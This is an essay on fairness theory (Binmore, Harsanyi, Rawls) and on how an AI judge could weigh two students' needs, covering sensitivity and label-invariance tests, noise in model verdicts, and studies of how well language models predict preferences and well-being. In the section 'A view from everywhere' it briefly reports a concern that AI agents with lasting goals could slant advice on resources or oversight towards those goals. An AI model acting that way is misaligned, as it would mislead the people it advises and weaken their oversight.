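With equal indices, the egalitarian rule picks place 6, where each of them gains 24, and the utilitarian rule picks place 8, where the total is 58. Doubling Ana's index changes both results.

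| Indices (Ana : Ben) | Egalitarian rule | Utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | Place 6 (Ana 28, Ben 26) | Place 8 (Ana 40, Ben 18) |
| 2 : 1 | Place 8 (Ana 40, Ben 18) | Place 3 (Ana 16, Ben 34) |

A larger index helps Ana under the egalitarian rule and hurts her under the utilitarian one. If each unit counts for less when it goes to Ana, a rule that maximises the total will give more units to Ben, while a rule that equalises gains must give Ana more units to match his gain. Two judges using different rules could therefore agree that Ana's index is 2, yet one could put her at the top of the list and the other at the bottom.

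### Who enforces the agreement?

Binmore derives both rules from the same imagined bargain. Ana and Ben negotiate without knowing which of them they will turn out to be, and each expects an even chance of being either. Harsanyi's observer decides alone, but Ana and Ben have to agree, and they may use different exchange rates. Binmore predicts their deal with the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the two bargainers' gains. If they share an exchange rate, neither has an advantage behind the veil, and the result depends on whether anyone will enforce the agreement.

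Suppose the indices are equal. Place 8 gives a gain of 36 to whoever turns out to be Ana and 16 to whoever turns out to be Ben, an average of 26. Place 6 gives 24 in either role. Both bargainers prefer place 8 in advance, and they will go there if an outside agency enforces their deal, which is Harsanyi's utilitarian result.

Without an enforcer, nothing makes the person who turns out to be Ben accept the result of an imaginary coin toss that he lost. He could ask for another toss, but at place 6 he has no reason to, because he would gain 24 either way. Binmore concludes that a deal no one enforces must offer the same rescaled gain in both roles, which is the egalitarian rule. He thinks Rawls was wrong to use maximin for choices under risk, but he reaches a conclusion close to Rawls's without it.

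Harsanyi and Rawls both assumed that people would stick to the imagined deal. Binmore (2007) complains in *The Origins of Fair Play* that Harsanyi invented "moral commitment" for this purpose, and Rawls "natural duty". A government that reliably carried out what citizens had fairly agreed would have a reason to be utilitarian. But officials have their own interests, and this argument for utilitarianism fails once we treat them as players in the same game.

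Binmore's evidence against inner commitment comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each does better still by cheating. Binmore reports that nearly all laboratory subjects cheat after playing it for money about ten times. By contrast, Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, finds overwhelming experimental evidence that people care about more than themselves and their relatives. In his view, some people return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off, and a few such people can give everyone else a reason to behave well. If he is right, many real agreements fall somewhere between full enforcement and none, and we can't tell from Binmore's two cases which rule would apply to them.

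### How a society settles on a rate

Binmore's account of where the rates come from begins with food sharing. Vampire bats die if they find no blood for several nights, and they share blood with roostmates who have helped them before, including unrelated ones. Early humans faced a similar risk. When two foragers agree in advance how the lucky one will share with the unlucky one, they bargain without knowing which of them will be lucky. To bargain behind Rawls's veil, each only has to imagine being another person instead of a possible future self.

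Such bargains need a rate for trading one person's gains against another's, and the first such rate came from the family. According to Hamilton's rule in biology, natural selection favours caring for relatives in proportion to the genes they share, so a full cousin counts for one eighth as much as oneself. Binmore suggests that people then extended the practice to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives. Biology doesn't fix how closely related an honorary cousin is, so this came to depend on custom. Children learn the local indices by imitating people they admire. Binmore compares fairness to language because its underlying structure is the same everywhere, while the indices differ between societies and between situations within one society.

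Binmore explains agreement differently from Harsanyi. Harsanyi wanted people behind the veil to forget even their empathetic preferences and form new ones, which would coincide because fully rational people in identical situations think alike. Binmore asks how ordinary people could work out what such beings would prefer, and why they should adopt those preferences. His bargainers forget who they are but keep the empathetic preferences that their culture gave them. In *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, he claims that social evolution tends to give everybody the same empathetic preference. Ana and Ben would then agree because they grew up under the same customs, but two equally well-informed people from different societies might not.

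Binmore uses the idea of an empathy equilibrium to explain why social evolution settles on one rate and not another. In an empathy equilibrium, nobody would gain by lying about their empathetic preferences when bargaining behind the veil, even if they could make everyone believe the lie. Gains here are judged by the preferences people really have. Outside an equilibrium, someone who holds or professes a different rate can get more from the bargain. Others notice and copy that person, so the old rate starts to become less common.

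Binmore argues that this process changes the indices until the egalitarian rule picks the same outcome as face-to-face haggling would. In the example, the Nash bargaining solution is place 7, where the product of the gains is 30 × 20 = 600, compared with 576 at places 6 and 8. The egalitarian rule picks place 7 when the indices are in the ratio 30 to 20, or 3 : 2. Binmore would expect this ratio to evolve if people played the game for long enough. At 3 : 2 the utilitarian total is the same at every place from 3 to 8, so place 7 is also among the utilitarian's best choices. Once the indices have fully adjusted, nobody has a reason under either rule to object to the outcome of haggling.

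In Binmore's theory, fairness still has a role because the indices change slowly. They are fixed within a single decision, and people can use them to settle a new problem quickly, without haggling. The answer may differ from the one they would reach by bargaining. This difference disappears only over a longer period, perhaps generations, as the indices adapt to that kind of problem.

### How good is the evidence?

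The most direct support comes from psychologists' experiments on how people divide a surplus. Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, summarises their finding as a law, often called equity theory, that people think a division is fair when each person's gain is proportional to their worth. The egalitarian rule has the same form, with the social index in place of worth.

But almost any division fits a law of this form if we can choose the indices afterwards. Gains of 36 and 16 at place 8, for example, are proportional if Ana's worth is 9 and Ben's is 4. Binmore says that progress has been slow because psychologists had no theory to predict how worth varies with the situation. His own theory makes a prediction because it ties the indices to the bargaining solution. A good way to test it would be to have groups play a game like this one many times, change what people get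 if they fail to agree, and see whether their views about fairness change too. The equity experiments support the proportional rule, but they don't show that an empathy equilibrium fixed the proportions.

Binmore also relies on anthropology. Hunter-gatherers as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari shared food, especially meat, on very equal terms and tolerated no bosses. This fits the egalitarian rule only if nobody outside an agreement helped to enforce it, and Binmore counts strong peer pressure as outside enforcement. He acknowledges that his argument requires prehistoric bands to have been so anarchic that two people had to enforce their own deals. But he later describes foragers who mostly comply because their fellows will punish them if they don't, and he says a woman may grab food from a man if the rest of the group agrees that he has too much. That sounds a lot like peer pressure,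 which by Binmore's argument should have made foragers utilitarian.

Seabright questions whether a sense of justice would have been useful to these bands. If members watched each other closely enough to deter cheating, they could have bargained openly and would not have needed one. If they often went unwatched, selfish members would have cheated on the agreements it picked out. Binmore can reply that fairness saved them the time and trouble of bargaining over every meal. But Seabright doubts that a group could be close enough to enforce its rules and yet unable to meet now and then to settle them.

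The economist Robert Sugden, replying to the lecture that became *The Origins of Fair Play*, doubted that people use anything like an imagined bargain. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, whoever arrives first usually goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they think it unfair when someone breaks it. They don't need to compare utilities. Binmore agreed that conventions develop gradually, but maintained that Rawls and Harsanyi had found something real about fairness in particular. Sugden's explanation is simpler for the crossroads, but less helpful for Ana and Ben's money, where no established convention decides between them and somebody has to ask who needs it more.

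### Power in the exchange rate

Suppose the indices have settled at 3 : 2, and then Ana becomes unable to follow the course without these study sessions, so a failure to agree would leave her at −20 instead of 4. Nothing has changed for Ben. Haggling now leads to place 5, where the product of the gains is 42 × 28 = 1,176. The egalitarian rule also picks place 5, because 42/3 and 28/2 are both 14. Ana's utility falls from 34 to 22 and Ben's rises from 22 to 30, only because Ana needs the sessions more. Her greater need weakened her bargaining position, and under the egalitarian rule the resulting worse outcome for her counts as fair.

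The indices can also reflect inequalities of power. Ślepowroński reports an objection by Mozaffar Qizilbash (2009) that if people's empathetic preferences have adapted to such inequalities, using them in the original position defeats its purpose. Rawls introduced the veil to keep status from influencing the choice of principles, but here status would still influence it through the exchange rate. Qizilbash's objection resembles Sen's complaint about adaptive preferences, except that it concerns a whole society's view of how much each person's gains should count. Christoph Schmidt-Petri (2006) similarly objected that Binmore's egalitarianism permits inequalities that most egalitarians would call arbitrary.

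Freedom to leave limits some of this. Seabright points out that a forager who got a bad deal could walk away but a slave could not, which may explain why many societies between the first farms and modern industry were so unequal. Binmore also doesn't think that fairness always favours the powerful. He predicts that people everywhere will consider it fair for someone of high status to take a smaller share than someone of lower status. But he remarks elsewhere that a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table who took too much of his favourite dish would have been in trouble, so it isn't obvious whether higher status will raise or lower a person's fair share in a given case.

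Binmore accepts the main point of the objection. He writes that standards of comparison "will necessarily reflect the underlying power structure of a society". In his view, fairness evolved as a way of balancing power and was never a substitute for it. He says that he has no source of moral authority and that everyone else, including his critics, is "in precisely the same boat". People who want a different society can still try to bring it about if enough of them are close to power, but he thinks they should first ask what is feasible. He suggests that a campaign against slavery in the ancient world would have been pointless because even Aristotle believed that some peoples were slaves by nature.

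This is a good reply to someone who claims to have derived the correct indices from the nature of reason, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a comparison is accurate. Suppose Robbins's visitor comes from a society where everyone, including the lower caste, has learned to count a gain for the upper caste as ten times the same gain for the lower caste. They share a standard, which may even be an empathy equilibrium. If an index only records a custom, nobody in that society is making a mistake. But if the visitor says that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from the same meal, he is making a claim about how people fare. Other people's agreement is poor evidence for that claim if they all learned it from the same hierarchy.

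Binmore's theory may also weaken the standard it explains. Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that the theory is open to moral scepticism. Someone who learns that an index came from an old balance of power has a reason to stop trusting it. Ślepowroński thinks this doubt applies only to fairness norms, mostly when they are used on a large scale, and would keep them for local matters where people know one another and share roughly the same indices. Binmore would like the original position to be used for large reforms, although he often warns against applying small-group habits to whole societies.

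A judge who adopts a society's exchange rates will at least reach verdicts that people there recognise as fair, and Binmore is probably right that those people would resist many other verdicts. Swapping names and group labels would expose a rate that favours Ben only because of his caste, but it would reveal nothing wrong with place 5, which disadvantages whichever student needs the sessions more. The judge would therefore also have to ask whether needing an agreement should count against someone.

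## What would an AI judge have to do to meet this standard?

Harsanyi, Arrow and Sen disagreed about how to weigh Ana's needs against Ben's, but a judge who follows any of them has to take much the same four steps. An AI judge could work through these steps in order and record the result of each.

1. Describe each position. Ana and Ben have four between them, and each description needs the facts that affect how that person would fare, such as whether Ana signs or whether Ben can borrow a computer. The judge leaves out names and group labels, and lists the facts that nobody has supplied.
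2. Project into each position with the tastes of the person who holds it. The judge estimates how good it is to be Ana without an interpreter, given what Ana wants. The estimates must rank her two positions as she does, which is Sen's identity axiom.
3. Compare the positions across people. The judge puts the estimates on one scale, gives a range where the evidence is thin, and marks any comparison it can't make.
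4. Combine the comparisons by a rule stated in advance, such as the largest total or leximin. The verdict can be X, Y, a tie, or a finding that the answer depends on an unsettled comparison.

These steps do not determine which rule to use. Adding up welfare favours the interpreter and leximin favours the laptop, so whoever runs the fund has to choose a rule and take responsibility for that choice. Stating the rule in advance stops the judge from picking whichever one supports a verdict it has already reached.

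Recording the steps separately makes mistakes easier to find. If the judge rates Ana's life with an interpreter at 60 instead of 90, Ana can see the figure and dispute it. But a language model can write out four plausible steps and still reach its verdict in some other way. One check is to replace the figures from the third step and see whether the verdict fits the new ones.

### Two tests

To meet this standard, an AI judge would have to change its verdict when someone's needs, tastes or circumstances change enough to matter (relevant sensitivity), and keep it the same when names or groups change places but circumstances do not (label invariance). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) sets the same two requirements for any coherent policy, whatever moral views it expresses.

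To test relevant sensitivity, we change one fact and keep the rest. Suppose Ben already owns a good laptop and only wants a lighter one, so his welfare without the fund's help is 58 instead of 30. A judge who follows leximin should then switch to the interpreter, because Ana would be worse off without help, at 55, than Ben would be. Or suppose Ana's lectures already have good captions, so her welfare without an interpreter is 80 instead of 55. Total welfare is then 120 with the interpreter and 140 with the laptop, so a judge who adds up welfare should switch to the laptop. To test label invariance, we call the deaf student Ben and the hearing student Ana, and change nothing else.

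| Case | Largest total | Leximin | Always splits equally | Always favours "Ana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Interpreter | Laptop | Half each | Interpreter |
| Hearing student already owns a good laptop | Interpreter | Interpreter | Half each | Interpreter |
| Deaf student already has good captions | Laptop | Laptop | Half each | Interpreter |
| Names exchanged | Interpreter | Laptop | Half each | Laptop |

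A judge that always splits the money equally passes the label test, because swapping the names cannot change its verdict. But it fails the sensitivity test, because it gives Ben half the money even when he has a good laptop, and may leave Ana with only half the price of an interpreter. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would look perfectly invariant under their own method.

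Each test needs a score. Let p be the share of runs in which the judge pays for the interpreter, counting an equal split as half. For relevant sensitivity, we use changes that ought to reverse the verdict under the stated rule:

R = average of d × (p_changed − p_original),

where d is 1 if the change should move the verdict towards the interpreter and −1 if it should move it towards the laptop. For label invariance,

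L = 1 − average of |p_swapped − p_original|.

A perfect judge scores 1 on both. The equal splitter gets R = 0 and L = 1, and the judge who always favours "Ana" gets 0 on both. If we want a single number, the square root of R × L is better than the ordinary average, because it gives the equal splitter 0 instead of 0.5. Libert and colleagues combine their own measures in a similar way, so that high scores on some measures cannot make up for a complete failure on another.

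They also test sensitivity in finer steps. In one of their cases, an AI agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises over five levels from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. As the price rises, the share of runs in which the agent recommends the upgrade should move in only one direction. This test catches erratic judges, but a judge whose share stays the same at every price also gets a perfect score, so R is still necessary.

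Fairness tests for language models have mostly covered only the second demand. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They built a paired test in which half the questions call for different treatment and half for the same treatment. One score is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. The other falls when the model treats groups differently in the second half. Telling models from late 2024 to be unbiased nearly always lowered the first score. A developer who works on label invariance alone can therefore make a judge less sensitive to real differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses the same two measures.

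In one of their questions, a shop bans headwear, and the model has to recognise that a hijab may call for an exception and a baseball cap doesn't. Under the standard for Ana and Ben, the hijab belongs in the description of the wearer's position because she has a religious need to wear it. The word "deaf" belongs in Ana's description because the judge needs it to understand what an interpreter would do for her. A label test should swap only details that make no difference to how people fare. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency departments, leaves pregnancy and other sex-linked complaints out of its swaps for this reason. A judge may also guess someone's age or income from their name, so it is safest to state those facts in the case. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group, which helps to separate a reaction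 to one name from a reaction to the group.

### Telling bias from noise

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text, because it usually picks its words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing anything. On average, two runs on the same patient disagreed about a decision 8.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. Turning off the random choice of words removed the disagreement in three of four models on the team's own computer, but a model reached through an online service still gave inconsistent decisions.

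A verdict that changes after a name swap might therefore have changed anyway. If the names make no difference, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the swap moves the probability from p₀ to p₁, the expected rate of disagreement between the two versions is

½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)².

The part in brackets is noise, and the names add only the square of their effect. Suppose the judge pays for the interpreter in 60 per cent of runs when the deaf student is called Ana and in 70 per cent when the same student is called Ben. Verdicts on the two versions differ 46 per cent of the time, and noise alone would produce 45 per cent. If the judge instead pays in 90 per cent of the runs with Ben, the verdicts differ only 42 per cent of the time, which is less than the 48 per cent for repeated runs of the original. An auditor who compared 42 with 48 would conclude that the names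 didn't matter, even though changing the name had raised the student's chance of getting an interpreter by 30 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating both versions, reporting the noise separately for each kind of decision, and testing which way the changes go. If exchanging names in many cases changes 20 verdicts, and 15 of the changes favour whoever is called Ben, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time. But a test of direction can miss biases that cancel out, such as favouring "Ana" in medical cases and "Ben" in financial ones. L can still detect these because it does not depend on direction.

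L needs a correction of its own. With ten runs of each version, a judge whose true p is 0.5 under both sets of names would still show an average gap of about 0.18 by chance. We can measure this by comparing two batches of runs of the unchanged case. If G_same is the average gap between those batches and G_swap is the average gap after exchanging names, then

L = 1 − max(0, G_swap − G_same).

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind. It reports shifts in moral choices as multiples of the drift between two sets of unchanged runs. R doesn't need the subtraction, because chance errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but it still requires enough runs. With 100 runs of each version, the 10-point difference between 60 and 70 per cent has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

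If two claims are equal, a good judge can recommend a coin toss every time. A model that funds the interpreter in half its runs and the laptop in the other half is erratic, and if it gives confident reasons each time, it misleads the students about why they won or lost.

### A view from everywhere

Human judges cannot fully set aside their own lives. A wealthy person who imagines not knowing their income has still spent a lifetime being wealthy. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models may have an advantage. A model has no class, childhood or family and loses nothing when taxes rise, but its training text contains the arguments of rich and poor, employers and workers. It might approach impartiality by combining many identities, rather than removing them as Rawls proposed. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's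 "view from nowhere".

This is a hypothesis. According to the abstract, the paper includes data comparing people with models, but Draft 2.0 contains none. Its useful contribution so far is a research programme, in which Neuman proposes putting the same dilemma to a model under several conditions.

| Condition | Instruction to the model in Ana and Ben's case |
|---|---|
| Default | Decide, with no identity assigned |
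| Situated | Decide as the deaf student, or as the hearing one |
| Veiled | Decide without knowing which student you will be |
| Equal-probability | Decide with an equal chance of being either |
| Population-weighted | Decide with chances that match the size of each group |

An impartial judge should give the same verdict whichever student's place it takes, but its verdict may reasonably differ between the veiled and equal-probability conditions. A model given no probabilities could follow Rawls and buy the laptop, while a model given an equal chance of being each student could follow Harsanyi and buy the interpreter.

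Population weights differ from equal chances only if the equal chances are of being in each group, rather than of being each individual. Suppose one student is in Ana's situation and nine are in Ben's, and the fund must help either her or all nine of them. Someone with an equal chance of being each student has a one-in-ten chance of being Ana, and would expect 36 from the interpreter and 59.5 from the laptops. An experimenter who asks for "equal chances" has to say whether they apply to groups or individuals, or two models could give different answers only because they interpreted the instruction differently.

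Neuman also proposes testing models on invented groups, called Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated size, income, state of health and exposure to risk. If a model decides differently when the same groups have familiar names, its associations with those names are affecting its decision. A further test makes a historically dominant group the worst off and gives a historically marginalised one control of most of the resources. A judge concerned with how people fare should help whoever is actually worse off. The case must state any lasting effects of the past, such as inherited wealth or poor schooling, because these are relevant circumstances.

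A model could pass the tests because it applies a principle, averages the opinions in its training text, repeats the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or has learned that inclusive language earns approval. Neuman wants to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after developers have trained them to be helpful and safe. The reason a model passes matters most in cases unlike the tests, because a judge that has learned to sound fair about familiar groups may do badly with a kind of need that its training rarely covered.

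Affluent and well-connected people write more of the training text, and outsiders write many of the descriptions of marginalised groups. A model trained mostly on hearing people's accounts of deafness might underestimate what an interpreter does for Ana, as a hearing observer might. Exchanging names would not reveal this, because the mistake depends on her deafness, not her name. The sensitivity test could also miss it if the estimate is too low but still moves in the right direction. A better check is to compare the model's estimates with those of deaf people who sign. Developers can add text by underrepresented groups, but Neuman points out that somebody must then decide how much weight each group gets, which is itself a question about justice.

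Models may also stop being disinterested. Neuman worries that AI agents with lasting goals and roles inside organisations could give advice on resources or oversight that favours those goals. An agent that a laptop company had set up to increase sales would be a poor judge between Ana and Ben.

### Can a model empathise?

Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024) define empathy by three conditions in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*. The empathiser shares some of the other person's feeling, imagines the situation from that person's point of view rather than their own, and keeps a sense of being a separate person. They argue that language models do not meet these conditions because models feel nothing and predict words instead of imagining a perspective.

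Kidder and colleagues think that people who say "my case is different" have a right to a decision-maker who seriously considers whether they are an exception to the general pattern. If a lender approved loans at random, an applicant with unusual circumstances might get the right answer, but only by luck, because those circumstances played no part in the decision. Models are not random, but according to Kidder and colleagues, they judge people by their similarity to others in a dataset and have access to a case only "on paper".

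The random lender would score 0 on R, so the sensitivity test already rules out that kind of failure. We can also give a judge an unusual fact about Ana and see whether the verdict changes. Kidder and colleagues accept that a sufficiently advanced model could take such a fact into account. When they asked GPT-4 about a job candidate who had stopped work to care for a dying parent, the model leaned towards reconsidering the candidate. Their argument is stronger for facts that nobody has written down. A person who met Ana might notice her struggling to follow a conversation she had described as fine.

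Projection requires understanding how things are for Ana, but it may not require feeling what she feels. Psychologists call the understanding cognitive empathy and the shared feeling affective empathy. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models do well on tests of cognitive empathy but score below people on affective empathy. This weakness may matter little when a judge must choose between two people, since a judge who shared Ana's distress more vividly than Ben's could easily favour her for that reason. Human empathy also tends to favour people like ourselves.

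Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, consider how AI's expressions of empathy affect people, leaving aside whether AI really empathises. When they tried out prompts themselves, ChatGPT, unlike people, did not seem to tire of expressing empathy or to prefer particular ethnic or religious groups. They also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage selfish behaviour. A kind reply is not evidence of projection, and neither R nor L gives credit for tone. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes replies that people like but that follow a template, and a reply that would comfort anyone need not contain anything about Ana.

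Kidder and colleagues argue that the effort of understanding someone is a form of respect, and that accuracy cannot replace it. If they are right, Ana loses something when a model decides her case, even if the model scores perfectly on tests and decides correctly. The fund could restore some of what she loses by having a person hear appeals.

### Who speaks for Ana?

Even if a model could predict everything Ana would say about her needs, the fund should still ask her. People have a right to take part in decisions about their lives, and predicting their answers correctly does not let them take part. Neuman writes that a government cannot meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls the practice "technocratic ventriloquism".

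Empathy from an AI judge may also feel different to the people concerned. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) cites earlier findings that people rate empathic messages from an AI highly when they don't know the source, but most feel less heard and supported once they learn it.

Under the four steps, Ana and Ben can correct the descriptions of their positions and the estimates of how they would fare. They can also challenge the rule, which an accountable person should have chosen. Both have a reason to exaggerate, so the judge doesn't have to accept every figure they give. It can ask both of them for the same kind of evidence, such as what work they were unable to do last term.

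### Bargains in place of comparisons

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) would have AI systems look for agreements instead. Their paper, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, starts from contractualism, the view that we should act on terms that the people affected would agree to under ideal conditions. Because real negotiations are slow and even simulated ones take computing power, they want an AI system to choose among less demanding approximations, from following an ordinary rule to simulating a bargain between the people affected, and to spend more effort when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

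In their formal version, the ideal agreement maximises the Nash product, the same product of gains that Binmore uses to predict bargains. If Δu_i is person i's gain and C is the cost of using method m, the system picks the method with the highest expected value of

(Δu_1 × Δu_2 × … × Δu_n) − C(m).

Levine and colleagues tried this idea on 240 decisions that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, for example by opening a protected file when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. Models that followed rules used little computation but often got these cases wrong. Models that simulated bargaining were almost always right but used the most computation. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between, and the smallest model seemed to benefit most from choosing. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers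 by asking what a bargain would produce, so the experiment shows that prompts can steer a model towards contractualist reasoning but doesn't test whether the bargains are fair.

The Nash product has a real advantage over the four steps, because it needs no common scale. If Robbins's visitor multiplies his own caste's satisfactions by ten, every product rises tenfold and the ranking of agreements stays the same. But for Ana and Ben this is also its weakness. If they get nothing without an agreement, the interpreter gives gains of 35 and 0, and the laptop gives gains of 0 and 30, so both products are zero. If they can agree to a lottery in which Ana wins with probability q, the product of their expected gains is

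35q × 30(1 − q) = 1,050 × q(1 − q),

which is largest when q is ½. Now suppose Ben already owns a good laptop and would gain only 2 points from a lighter one. The product becomes 70 × q(1 − q), which is still largest at ½. The ideal bargain gives Ben an even chance of a lighter laptop while Ana risks going without an interpreter. It treats names equally and fails the sensitivity test.

Levine and colleagues also allow an alternative to the Nash product, in which people agree on how much weight each person's welfare should get, and they suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. With equal weights, the fund pays for the interpreter in both versions of the case. But the judge then has to know that Ana's 35 points and Ben's 30 or 2 are on the same scale, so it again has to project and compare.

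Contractualism does better when everyone can gain. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. A judge can allow the party without comparing people's welfare. Their point about the effort of reaching a decision also applies to a judge who uses extended sympathy. A fund could lend out laptop chargers first-come, first-served, and keep the four steps for decisions like the one between Ana and Ben.

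## Can language models tell what matters to the person affected?

To decide between Ana and Ben, an AI judge has to estimate how good each outcome would be for the student who experiences it. This step is called projection, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 test abilities it requires. They suggest that language models can estimate what most people want well, but are much less reliable at estimating what a particular person wants.

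### Choosing between whole lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between pairs of life stories. They used 28 short biographies of invented people, covering work, family, friends, hobbies and death, and varied some of the details at random. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, household income was up to a third above or below a typical figure for the job, and some stories included a sentence about hardship at work or good health. In spring 2025, about 3,000 Americans read six pairs each, and about 2,000 of them later read six more. The question was always "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers then gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, telling it that it was an adult American. They had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training.

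GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

| Compared with one person's choice | Share of choices that match |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 74% |

The model has an advantage here because it answers more consistently than people do. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people sometimes state their true preference and otherwise answer at random. People repeat their own choice only 74 per cent of the time, which under this assumption means that about 30 per cent of their answers are random. Without the random answers, an average of 80 per cent of people would choose the more popular life in a pair. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered at once and in 92 per cent when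 it reasoned first, though both estimates have a standard error of about 12 points.

The same assumptions tell us how well a perfect predictor could do. People state their true preference in 85 per cent of their answers, because half of the random answers happen to be right. A predictor that always knew the majority's preference would therefore match

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71,

or 71 per cent of choices. One that knew what each individual truly preferred would match 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 comes close to the first figure, but a judge who has to adopt Ana's own preferences needs to come close to the second.

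Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, money and living a long life. GPT-5.4 changed many of its choices, but it still matched no more than 68 per cent of people's choices. The added information did not help it predict where a person differed from the majority.

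### How much is a longer life worth?

A judge who adds up welfare needs to know how large each gain is, as well as which outcome people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues measured the size of gains by dividing each feature's effect on choices by the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it responded 1.84 times as strongly to a longer life as people did, and 1.27 times as strongly to a higher income. Relative to income, it therefore valued longevity about 1.45 times as highly as people did.

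| Value relative to income, compared with people | Longevity | Hardship at work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 44% higher | 32% lower |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 126% higher | 75% higher |

The human figures are uncertain, and only the 126 per cent figure clearly differs from what people's choices imply. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting those choices but worse at matching the trade-offs they imply. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition.

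Even the smaller errors would matter in Ana and Ben's case, because overestimating Ben's gain by a fifth is enough to change which outcome has the largest total.

Which story came first also affected GPT-5.4's answers. When it answered immediately, this effect was about five times as strong as in people and went in the opposite direction. An AI judge should therefore see each pair of positions in both orders.

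### Whose tastes did the model use?

These choices are close to the ones Harsanyi wanted from his impartial observer, because each story describes a position and the reader chooses which one they would rather occupy. The results also bear on Harsanyi's and Arrow's belief that fully informed observers would agree. People who read only a few paragraphs about each life agreed a good deal, but on average a fifth of them truly preferred the life that the majority rejected.

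Harsanyi's observer must adopt the tastes of the person in the story, but the participants chose by their own tastes. In one sample story, Mia tours with her brothers playing folk music, never marries, and devotes herself to the band until she dies of meningitis. GPT-5.4 compared her life with that of a married person who had meaningful work, a higher income and six more years of life. In summaries of its reasoning, the model counted not having a family of her own against Mia's life, although nothing in the story suggests that she wanted one. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would require the observer to share her devotion to music.

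A model could therefore predict the majority's choices perfectly and still be wrong about Ana. Most Americans can hear and do not sign, so many would probably make Ben's mistake about the captions, and the model would repeat it.

The study also involved no gambles between lives, so it cannot supply the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that Harsanyi's formula adds up.

### Predicting how satisfied people are

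Studies of life satisfaction come closer to projection because they compare a model's estimate with the person's own answer. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, used the World Values Survey, which asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries and had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B estimate each person's satisfaction from a description. The descriptions included income, health, education and how much freedom the person felt they had.

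On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' estimates were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 points for an ordinary statistical regression. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey, which the models were not given. Still, the difference of up to 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

All four models gave too little weight to perceived freedom and too much to unemployment and poor health, and three gave too much weight to education. A judge with the same biases might overestimate how much deafness itself lowers Ana's welfare and underestimate how much she gains from being able to join any conversation she likes.

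The models also made countries look too similar. Adjusted for people's circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They underestimated the high satisfaction in Mexico and Colombia and overestimated the low satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Their errors tended to be larger in poorer countries and where fewer people use the internet, probably because those countries supply less of the training text. Extra income is associated with a larger rise in satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same rise everywhere.

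Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked about people who heard messages from mythical beings or kept an ancient dragon, neither of which the papers had mentioned. Estimates from GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually as the wording moved from one fake claim towards the other. Claude's changed much less.

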